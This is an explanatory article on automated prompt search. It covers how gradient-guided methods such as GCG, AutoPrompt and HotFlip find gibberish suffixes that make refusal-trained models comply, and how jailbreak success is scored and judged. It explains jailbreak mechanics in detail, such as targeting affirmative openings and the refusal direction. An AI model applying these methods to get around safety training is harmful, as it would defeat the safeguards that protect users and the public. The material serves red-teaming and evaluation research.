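# Automated search for short prompt strings: how the methods work, and why nonsense strings can steer language models

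## Prompts, tokens and the size of the search

Automated prompt search uses a computer program to find text that changes what a language model writes. A language model is a program that continues text, and the text it continues is its prompt. Changing a few words of a prompt can greatly change the continuation. It is rarely obvious beforehand which words will do this, so researchers have a program try thousands of alternatives and keep the ones that work best, which are often gibberish. Some researchers want a model to do better at an ordinary task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Others want to know whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests will still refuse when someone adds the worst possible string to the request.

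### Tokens, templates and refusals

Software splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model then computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which introduced the search method GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) write this as $p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n})$, the probability of token $x_{n+1}$ given the $n$ tokens before it. The application picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

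The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. For example, if a model gives "very" a probability of 0.1 after "The sky is", and "blue" a probability of 0.3 after "The sky is very", then "very blue" has a probability of 0.03 after "The sky is". Adding another sentence in front will change both token probabilities, and a prompt search looks for text that changes them in a desired way.

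Someone who types a message to a chatbot writes only part of the prompt. The application usually puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) first, then a marker that opens the user's turn, then the message, then a marker that opens the assistant's turn. This fixed frame is called the chat template. Its markers are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as vocabulary entries reserved for marking structure. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that different model families use very different markers for the same role. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that how safely models handled harmful requests depended on which parts of the template the researchers had removed.

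Some searches look for a suffix, a short string of tokens to add after the user's request. The template puts the marker that opens the assistant's turn after the user's message, and the user cannot alter that marker, so the suffix never comes directly before the reply it is meant to influence. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) points out that the closest earlier search method assumed control of the last tokens before the model's output, which makes the search much easier.

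Refusals come from training too. A model that has had only its first round of training doesn't refuse requests, because it continues the text it is given without really answering. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with governors, senators and fragments of a calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, writes two sentences about Bush and stops.

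That further training includes instruction fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example answers and adjust it token by token, and preference fine-tuning, in which they compare whole responses. Comparing responses lets them teach the model what to avoid as well as what to produce. Refusal training uses this method to favour responses that decline harmful requests over those that comply.

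Such training changes next-token probabilities. After a harmful request, the words of a refusal become likely and the words of a compliant answer become unlikely. The model still assigns some probability to every token in its vocabulary, so a compliant answer remains possible. An adversarial suffix is a string that a program has optimised to make that answer likely again when appended to the request.

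How a program can search for prompts depends on its access to the model. With white-box access, it has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if any one of the numbers fed into the model changed slightly. With black-box access, it sees only outputs. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) drew this distinction in *HotFlip* for programs that classify text, and expected white-box attacks to reveal much larger weaknesses than black-box attacks would. People studying a commercial model from outside normally have only black-box access. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that a company that offers a model only through an interface gives its users no gradients, and that gradients often take a lot of computation even for people who can get them.

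### One problem with two uses

Hold the request fixed, and the template with it, and call all of that $c$. Choose an output whose probability should rise, the target string $y^{*}$. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the vocabulary and $k$ the number of tokens in the suffix $s$. The problem is then

$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{V}^{k}} L(s), \qquad L(s) = -\log p(y^{*}\mid c, s).$$

The loss, $L$, is zero when the model is certain to produce the target string and grows as the target becomes less likely. In the example above, "very blue" has a loss of about 3.5. Zou and colleagues pose the same problem in slightly different notation. Their target string is the opening of a reply that agrees to the request, on the theory that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue.

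The formula also applies to harmless goals. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for instructions that make a model answer ordinary questions correctly. The search looks for the instruction with the highest average score over a set of questions and answers, using one of two scores. The first is the log-probability of the right answer. Raising it is the same as lowering the loss above, with the right answer in place of the compliant opening. The second score counts correct answers. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the general problem so that it allows any such measure of performance.

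Both uses can involve averaging over many questions. To find a single suffix that works for many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses over 25 of them.

When the target is a right answer, it is the output the researcher wants, but a compliant opening only stands in for a compliant reply, and a model can produce the opening without complying in the rest. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, the open chat model Vicuna once produced the insult that the search targeted and then added that it was only kidding.

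*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) gives a harmless example of what such a search produces. The researchers used RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, and had a program search for a few tokens to put between a film review and a blank. For the review "a real joy.", the resulting prompt is "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", followed by the blank. With its weights unchanged, RoBERTa judged 91.4% of test reviews correctly using these added words, compared with 85.2% using "this movie was", which the researchers had written by hand before running the search.

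The comparison slightly favours the gibberish prompt, because the program also chose which words in the blank would count as favourable or unfavourable, while the hand-written version used "fantastic" and "terrible". This difference may account for some of the 6.2 points.

### How many strings there are

Suppose that the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the suffix has 20 positions. Each position can take any token, so the number of suffixes is

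$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 1.3\times 10^{90}.$$

In the runs that Zou and colleagues used to compare methods, GCG tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total. That is about two in every $10^{85}$ possible 20-token suffixes. Changing a single token of the starting suffix can produce $20 \times 31{,}999 = 639{,}980$ other strings, which is more than an entire GCG run tests.

The search only needs a suffix that is good enough, and there may be a great many of those. If one string in a trillion worked (an invented figure), there would be about $10^{78}$ working strings, but 256,000 random draws would still have only roughly one chance in four million of hitting any of them. The number of solutions therefore can't by itself explain why these programs succeed. They must be trying strings that are much more likely to work than random ones.

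### Why small steps fail

The same sort of problem is easy with images. A pixel's brightness is a number that can change slightly, for example from 0.500 to 0.501. The gradient shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's brightness. A small step in that direction almost always lowers the loss a little, and these reductions add up over a few hundred steps.

Tokens can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can. Token number 4,217 in the vocabulary is unrelated to token number 4,218, and there is nothing between them. The model does convert each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a researcher with white-box access can adjust those numbers gradually. The result, called a soft prompt, may work well, but it generally matches no token in the vocabulary, so nobody can type it into a chatbot. Deng and colleagues observe that it also can't be used with any other model. Replacing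 each adjusted embedding with that of the nearest real token is a large change, and the gradient is a reliable guide to the loss only for small ones.

Carlini and colleagues tested both image and text attacks in 2023. They attacked open models that accept pictures as well as text, starting from an image of random pixels and changing it in at most 500 small steps, and produced the intended toxic output every time. They then tested two existing text search methods, ARCA and GBDA, letting each adjust thirty tokens. Neither succeeded in more than 8% of cases against Vicuna, which is also the language component of Mini GPT-4, one of the models the image attack broke. An image has far more numbers to adjust than thirty tokens do, so the discreteness of text may not fully explain the difference.

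The 8% may reflect the weakness of the searches rather than the success of Vicuna's training. To check, the same researchers built tests with a guaranteed solution. They tried up to a million strings on GPT-2, a small older model, noted rare outputs that some of the strings produced, and ran the two searches to find strings that would produce those same outputs. ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they still passed only 30.6% and 9.5%. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, and this applies to every later claim that a model has withstood a particular method.

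### From HotFlip to GCG

A gradient can roughly predict the effect of a swap, even though text can't be changed in small steps. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this idea in 2017 to build HotFlip, which they aimed at a classifier that sorted news stories and read them character by character. One forward pass and one backward pass gave them an estimate for every possible character swap, whereas a plain search would have to run the classifier on each one. Changing a single letter in the word "mood" was enough to move a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from world news to science and technology.

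HotFlip tailored its changes to one text at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same estimate to look for one string that would work on any input. They found that putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of favourable film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and that strings found using one model often worked on others. Because such strings are easy to spot, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) looks for natural-sounding ones. AutoPrompt (2020), which shares two authors with the 2019 paper, used the search to make a model more accurate instead. Two methods from 2022 didn't use the target model's gradients. RLPrompt trained a small network, by trial and reward, to write the prompt tokens. Zhou and colleagues' APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) had a language model propose whole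 instructions in plain English and kept the ones that scored best.

Search methods took longer to succeed at suppressing refusals. In a 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search might get harmful output from models trained to refuse. The GCG paper, which Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote, confirmed this within the year. GCG uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, then computes the exact loss for a sample of them. Zou and colleagues report that it made Vicuna-7B produce a specified string word for word in 88% of cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt's search. Suffixes they had optimised on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots of the day, often on some and hardly ever on others.

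Three questions remain. How does a program that tests 256,000 strings out of $10^{90}$ find one that works? Why does a string that makes no sense to people steer a model that learned from human writing? And why would a string fitted to one model's weights have any effect on another model?

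## How a candidate string is scored

A search program keeps or discards each candidate string based only on its score. Searches for strings that overcome a model's refusals mostly use the loss on a target string, while searches for better task prompts often count correct answers. Neither score measures exactly what the researcher cares about, so a search that tries thousands of strings is likely to find some that score well without doing what the researcher wants.

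### The loss on a target string

Written out token by token, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}),$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are the tokens of the target string and $t_{<i}$ means the target tokens before the $i$-th.

Suppose the prompt ends with "Tomorrow will be" and the three-token target is "sunny and warm". With some candidate string in the prompt, the model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.5, then "and" 0.8, then "warm" 0.9 (invented numbers). The whole target has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. If another candidate raises the probability of "sunny" to 0.7 and leaves the other two probabilities unchanged, the loss falls to about 0.69 and the program ranks that candidate higher.

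This score takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. The program places the whole target after the prompt, runs the model once and reads off the probability of each target token.

When the target is exactly the output the researcher wants, the loss is a decent guide to whether a string will work. Zou and colleagues tested whether strings could make a model produce a target text word for word. On Vicuna-7B, GCG reached an average loss of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for AutoPrompt's search, and succeeded much more often. On Llama 2, GCG had a loss of 0.3 and a success rate of 57%, while AutoPrompt's search had a loss of 0.9 and a success rate of 3%. Two other methods never got the loss below 2 on either model and never produced an exact match.

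The loss can still rank the worse of two candidates higher. Take a target of ten tokens, again with invented numbers. Candidate A gives the first token a probability of 0.3 and the other nine 0.99 each, for a loss of about 1.29. Candidate B gives all ten tokens 0.85, for a higher loss of about 1.63. But many applications always pick the most likely token. If a refusal word has a probability of 0.6 at the first position under A, then A produces a refusal every time, while B produces the target every time. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work that attributed failed attacks to this sort of problem with the first token.

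### Why searches target an affirmative opening

Zou and colleagues decided against using a complete answer to the request as the target. A request has many acceptable answers, and the model may assign the one the researcher wrote a much lower probability than the others. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted suffixes that would work on many.

The search targets a compliant opening that also restates the request. For a harmless request, it might be "Of course, this is a recipe for bread". If the target were a single agreeable word, the search could succeed with a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, since the model would readily agree to that.

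*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives a likely reason why a model that starts to comply tends to continue. Safety fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply, so after a long enough opening, the model continues much as it would have before that training. As a remedy, the paper suggests training models on conversations in which the assistant agrees, then backtracks and refuses.

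Newer models can begin with the target sentence and still not give a useful answer. Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the usual affirmative openings as targets on Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and labelled 800 replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply was complete, on topic and realistic, and roughly 90% of attacks failed on each model. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely did. Gemma 2 typically began with the target sentence, then stopped short or gave a useless reply, such as a sarcastic one.

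They also found that lowering the loss further barely helped. Outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete and useless replies became more common, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. To test whether a weak search was to blame, they inserted the target opening into the model's reply themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, and let the model continue. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate hardly rose. The main problem is therefore the score, and a better search for the same target wouldn't fix it.

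A suffix can make the target opening likely but rarely produce an answer, because the probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that start with it, including the useless ones. As an invented example, suppose one suffix makes the opening 90% likely and 10% of the continuations answer the request, while another makes it 50% likely and 60% of them do. The first gets an answer 9% of the time and the second 30%, yet the first has the lower loss. An ideal score would add up the probabilities of all replies that answer the request, but there are far too many to list.

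A fixed opening can also be needlessly hard to reach. Llama 3 seldom starts a reply with the first word of the standard target. When Zhu and colleagues used a target closer to the model's normal style, GCG reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

### Scoring whole replies or internal activations

A more direct method scores the whole reply. The target model writes several replies to each candidate prompt, a second model (the judge) grades them, and the search favours prompts whose replies get higher grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a version of GCG that works this way, called GCG-REINFORCE. It doesn't assume that a compliant opening leads to a compliant reply, but it takes more compute than the ordinary loss because the target model has to write out its replies.

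The bigger problem is that the search now optimises against the judge. If the judge misclassifies some kind of harmless rambling as a harmful answer, strings that produce such rambling get high scores, and the search will tend to find them. It would be unwise to measure the search's success with the same judge.

Other searches score the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a token, rather than its output. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, scored a suffix by how far it reduced activity along the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. This score needs no target string, so it can't overfit to the wording of one, but it needs white-box access. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) applied a similar score to refusal and to a harmless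 direction associated with German. The suffixes had a much weaker effect on refusal than on German, but the model still refused less often with them than with no suffix. A score can also measure how closely a string reproduces another prompt's output probabilities.

### Accuracy on a small set of questions

For ordinary tasks, the program can put a candidate prompt in front of questions with known answers and count how many the model gets right. Researchers call these questions the development set. They tend to keep it small because the program has to test every candidate on every question, so 100 prompts and 50 questions require 5,000 answers.

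A small set gives a noisy score. Suppose that with a certain prompt the model would answer 60% of all possible questions correctly. On a random sample of 50, its accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.069.$$

So it will score between about 0.53 and 0.67 roughly two times in three, and outside that range the rest of the time.

The search reports the highest-scoring prompt, and that score is likely to be inflated by chance. Suppose 100 prompts each have a true accuracy of 0.60, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.069. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best prompt will appear to score about 0.60 + 2.5 × 0.069 ≈ 0.77. A researcher who reports this number is reporting a 17-point improvement that does not exist. With 1,000 such prompts, the highest score would be about 0.82.

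This calculation treats the scores as independent, but in practice all the prompts are tested on the same 50 questions. If every prompt gets 20 easy questions right and has a one-in-three chance on each of the other 30, the average score is still 0.60. The scores vary less, so the bias is smaller, but the best of 100 prompts still scores about 0.73.

Real prompts differ in quality. If their true accuracies vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.03 (an invented figure), and their scores are again independent, the highest-scoring of 100 prompts will appear to have an accuracy of about 0.79, but its true accuracy will be about 0.63 on average. The search has found a better prompt than most, but its score overstates the gain over an average prompt by a factor of about six.

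Researchers can correct the estimate with held-out data, which are questions set aside before the search and used only to test the winning prompt. Luck on the development set doesn't carry over to these questions, so the expected score in the example of 100 equally good prompts returns to 0.60. The new score still has a standard error of about 0.07 with 50 held-out questions and about 0.02 with 500. The correction works only once, because testing 20 finalists on the held-out questions and reporting the best score would select for luck again.

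The same precaution applies to searches for strings that overcome refusals. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and then tested it on 100 others. On Llama 2 it worked on 88% of the first group and 84% of the second, a difference well within sampling error. But both groups came from AdvBench, a set of test requests that Zou and colleagues had built. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for instructions for the same kind of weapon. Held-out requests that nearly repeat the training requests are a weak test of whether a suffix works more widely.

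### Judging whether an attack worked

After the search, researchers have to decide which replies count as successes. The oldest automatic method counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies. This is fast and reproducible, but it also counts gibberish, changes of subject and polite evasions as successes.

Model judges read the reply and grade it according to written instructions. StrongREJECT, the grader that Souly and colleagues built, has a model decide whether the reply is a refusal and then rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

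$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A reply that doesn't refuse and is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625. A refusal scores zero, as does a reply that is neither specific nor convincing.

Trained graders are smaller models fine-tuned on many graded replies. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on about 15,000 replies that the written-instruction grader had graded. HarmBench, another benchmark of attacks, has its own trained grader, fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B.

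Souly and colleagues paid people to grade 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1, then compared automated scoring methods against those grades. Phrase matching scored 0.48 too high on average, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo the attacks it rated highest tended to get low ratings from people. Several model judges scored 0.15 to 0.35 too high. Both versions of StrongREJECT and the HarmBench grader were within about 0.02 of the human average.

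This is partly because tricks that get past refusals often make the model less competent. Souly and colleagues tested 37 attack methods on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals, so its willingness to answer was not a factor. The methods that best suppressed refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. Phrase matching gives these worse answers full credit.

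Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of attack on three open models and applied three methods of judging. The mean success rate was 68.3% by refusal phrases, 20.0% by a trained classifier and 26.8% by a model following StrongREJECT's instructions. For Vicuna-7B and 50 requests, the two automated string searches among the attacks, GCG and a genetic search called AutoDAN, came out like this:

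| | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| GCG | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 4% | 64% |

Which search is better depends on the scoring method. GCG scores nine times as high as AutoDAN by the classifier, but AutoDAN scores almost twice as high as GCG by the StrongREJECT instructions. By those same instructions, Vicuna complied with 24% of the requests without any attack (top row), so GCG's suffixes added only ten points.

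Scores differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when scored by refusal phrases and 2.7% when scored by the StrongREJECT instructions. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies that Nguyen and colleagues checked, the model had only translated the request back into English.

The accuracy of the newer judges is also unsettled. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit, compared four of them with more than 6,000 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. Souly and colleagues found close agreement with human labels, but the two samples differ. The audit collected human labels only for replies that StrongREJECT's trained grader had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Its result shows that judges do poorly on hard cases, which newer models produce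 more often. Zhu and colleagues found the same problem with Gemma 2, where existing judges put the success rate at nearly 40% when the true rate was 10%.

### Why published rates are hard to compare

Even with a perfect judge, some published success rates wouldn't be comparable, because studies allow different numbers of tries per request. If a single reply succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent replies succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The study gave GCG one reply per request but used the best of 392 replies for its own method. With that many tries, a 1% chance per reply becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 fifty times, with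 the randomness of its token choices turned up, and counted at least one success on 83% of the requests.

Judges also make different errors on different models. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate that a study reports will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Take two models, each with a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one model, the reported rate is 60%. With 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, it is 46%. The second model looks safer, and it isn't. When true successes are rare the distortion is worse: a true rate of 10% with the first pair of error rates becomes 36%, and three quarters of the apparent successes are mistakes.

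Studies that name the same grader may not apply the same test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a modified StrongREJECT that rates how correct an answer is instead of how convincing it is. Nguyen and colleagues counted StrongREJECT scores above 0.5 as successes, while Zhu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6.

Three studies of GCG against Llama 2 reported success rates from 4% to 56%, partly because they judged success differently. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported 56% for suffixes optimised for one request at a time, counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues labelled responses by hand using stricter criteria and got roughly 10%. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran half as many steps as Zou and colleagues and got 34%, 4% or 18%, depending on the judge. All three groups attacked versions of Llama 2, so newer models with better safety training can't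 explain the lower figures.

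## Using gradients to choose token swaps

A score ranks only the strings already tried, so a search also needs a way to choose which strings to try next. GCG can test only a tiny share of the possible single-token swaps at each step, so it uses a gradient to choose which ones to test. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how each possible swap would change the score, and calculating it takes about as much computation as running the model two or three times.

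### Estimating every swap at once

The program represents the token at each position as a one-hot vector, which is a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token at that position is 1, and the rest are 0. The model multiplies this list by its embedding table to get the token's embedding. Users can only enter whole tokens, but the same arithmetic works on fractional entries such as 0.99 and 0.01, so the program can calculate the rate at which the loss would change if any entry rose slightly.

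Write $g_{i,v}$ for this rate for token $v$ at position $i$. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the loss kept changing at the same rates all the way, the swap would change it by

$$\Delta L \approx g_{i,b}-g_{i,a}.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give all the rates. For 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, that is 640,000 numbers.

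This is HotFlip's estimate. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to raise a classifier's loss, so their program looked for the largest increase, relying on the estimates alone. To make several changes to one text, it kept the ten best sequences of changes found so far, recomputed the gradient after each change and added up the estimated effects. Errors in the estimates probably mattered less there than they do for language models, because any wrong category counted as a success.

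AutoPrompt uses the estimate to shortlist the most promising tokens for one position in the prompt, then runs the model with each of them and keeps the one that performs best. Shin and colleagues tried shortlists of 10 and 100 tokens in their film-review experiments. They computed the gradient on one batch of training examples and tested the shortlisted tokens on another, so that a token wouldn't be chosen just because it suited the examples used to shortlist it.

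### The steps of GCG

GCG repeats the following steps. The numbers are the settings that Zou and colleagues used for a 20-token suffix.

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current suffix to get the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients. This gives 5,120 swaps.
3. Make 512 candidates. For each one, pick a position at random, pick a token at random from that position's shortlist, and put it into the current suffix.
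4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its exact loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix, and return to step 1.

Step 2 doesn't need to subtract $g_{i,a}$, because the current token is the same for every swap at a given position. Rank within the shortlist doesn't affect step 3, so the 256th token is as likely to be drawn as the first. The program uses the gradient only to discard the 99% or so of the vocabulary that isn't on the shortlist.

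Nearly all the computation goes into step 4. Testing every possible swap would take about 1,250 times as many runs of the model. After 500 iterations, the program has made up to 500 replacements, enough to replace every token in the suffix 25 times.

The loss can rise from one iteration to the next because step 5 takes the best of the 512 candidates even if the current suffix had a lower loss. It therefore makes sense to store the best suffix found so far.

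### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The vocabulary has five tokens: "sun", "warm", "tea", "lamp" and "please". The request is "Describe today's weather", the target string is the single token "sunny", and the current suffix is "tea lamp". With this suffix, the model gives "sunny" a probability of 0.10, so the loss is 2.30. The gradients are:

| | sun | warm | tea | lamp | please |
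|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 (now "tea") | −1.6 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Position 2 (now "lamp") | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Replacing "tea" with "sun" should change the loss by −1.6 − 0.2 = −1.8, which would bring it down to 0.50. With a shortlist of two tokens per position, there are four swaps to consider:

| New suffix | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| sun lamp | 0.50 | 2.10 |
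| warm lamp | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| tea warm | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| tea sun | 1.20 | 1.50 |

The gradient ranks "sun lamp" first, but "sun lamp" is actually the worst of the four. A sun lamp is a device, so the two words together make the model more likely to write about lamps than about the weather. The gradient at "tea lamp" contains little information about what "sun" will mean next to "lamp".

A program that relies on the ranking, as HotFlip does, would choose "sun lamp" and reach a loss of 2.10. Suppose GCG is limited to two tests and draws "sun lamp" and "tea warm" at random. It computes both losses and keeps "tea warm", which lowers the loss to 1.35 and raises the probability of "sunny" to 0.26. If AutoPrompt also has two tests and is working on the first position, it tries "sun lamp" and "warm lamp" and reaches 1.90. If it were working on the second position, it would match GCG's loss of 1.35.

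The estimate goes wrong because a swap is a large change. Imagine replacing "tea" with "sun" gradually, so that at stage $t$ the first position holds a mixture of $1-t$ parts "tea" and $t$ parts "sun". Suppose the loss along the way is

$$L(t) = 2.30 - 1.8\,t + 1.6\,t^2.$$

The gradient captures only the term $-1.8\,t$. The term it omits is 0.00016 at $t = 0.01$, which hardly matters, but at $t = 1$ it is 1.6 and cancels most of the predicted gain. A text search has to go all the way to $t = 1$, so it needs the exact test.

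Another remedy is to improve the estimate. ARCA, a search that Carlini and colleagues had tested without much success, computes gradients at several possible replacement tokens as well as at the current one. Zou and colleagues suggested combining this with GCG's practice of considering every position at once, but didn't try it.

### The comparison in 2023

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt and two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, which optimise mixtures of tokens. Each method optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps. In the hardest test, those tokens made up the entire user message, and the model had to produce a given text word for word. This test used 100 texts, drawn from a set with an average length of 16 tokens. The other tests used suffixes on harmful requests and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success.

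| | Vicuna-7B: exact text | Vicuna-7B: one suffix per request | Vicuna-7B: one suffix, 100 new requests | Llama 2: exact text | Llama 2: one suffix per request | Llama 2: one suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% | 57% | 56% | 84% |

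Both models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, date from 2023, so the table is mainly useful for comparing the methods. AutoPrompt and GCG both nearly reached the maximum at making Vicuna comply, but their results differed on the harder tests.

The only difference between the two searches is that AutoPrompt chooses one position first and tests swaps only there, while GCG spreads its tests over all 20 positions. If the best available swap is at position 14 and AutoPrompt is working on position 3, it can't find that swap at this step, however many tokens it tries. Zou and colleagues describe the change as seemingly minor and were surprised by how much it mattered.

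Their settings may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers gave both methods 512 tests per step and a shortlist of 256 tokens per position. AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position per step, so it had only 256 different swaps to test. If the researchers applied these settings literally, at least half of AutoPrompt's tests were repeats.

To find one suffix that works on many requests, GCG computes a gradient for each request, limits each gradient's length so that no request dominates, and sums the gradients. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than starting with all 25 requests.

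Surprisingly, on Llama 2 a single suffix worked on 84% of requests not used to find it, while suffixes made specially for each request worked only 56% of the time. Perhaps a search over many requests can't exploit quirks of one request's wording, and so finds a suffix that works more reliably. But the 84% comes from one suffix found in one run, while the 56% comes from 100 runs, so the higher figure may be luck. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

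### Mixing tokens and then choosing

PEZ and GBDA avoid swaps for as long as possible. They belong to a family of methods, known as continuous relaxations, that let each position hold something between tokens, optimise it in small steps, and convert the result into real tokens. In the most common version, each position holds a list of weights $\pi_{i,v}$ that are at least zero and add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings,

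$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{v} \pi_{i,v}\, e(v),$$

where $e(v)$ is the embedding of token $v$.

At the end, each position has to hold one token, which can undo much of the improvement. In the example above, the loss $L(t)$ is lowest at about $t = 0.56$, where a mixture of 56% "sun" and 44% "tea" has a loss of 1.79. Choosing the token with the larger weight gives "sun lamp", with a loss of 2.10. The mixture's loss was 0.51 lower than the original suffix's, but the loss for "sun lamp" is only 0.20 lower.

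Converting mixtures to single tokens can do more damage with 20 positions, because the search adjusted each mixture to work alongside the other 19 and the conversion changes them all at once. *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the loss rises sharply at this point because the optimised weights are usually spread over many tokens and so lie far from any single one.

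In GBDA, the program adds random noise to adjustable scores and turns them into weights:

$$\tilde\pi_{i,v} = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_{i,v}+n_{i,v})/T\big)}{\sum_{u}\exp\big((\theta_{i,u}+n_{i,u})/T\big)}.$$

$\theta$ stands for the scores, $n$ for the noise and $T$ for the temperature. At a low temperature, almost all the weight in each draw falls on a single token, so the model receives inputs close to real text during the search. But different draws can favour different tokens, and the formula doesn't force the scores to settle on one. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, note that a real text drawn from the result may fail even when the relaxed loss is low, so they draw several and test each. This worked against text classifiers, reducing the accuracy of one that sorted news stories from 95.1% to 2.5%, but in the 2023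 comparison the method failed to make a chat model produce a given text.

PEZ, from *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), keeps an adjustable embedding at each position in the prompt. At every step, it finds the real tokens nearest to these embeddings, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses it to move the adjustable embeddings. The gradient is therefore always computed for a prompt that someone could type. Many small moves can add up until a different token becomes the nearest, which changes the real prompt. But PEZ switches to the nearest token without comparing its exact loss with that of the alternatives, a comparison that helped GCG in the worked example.

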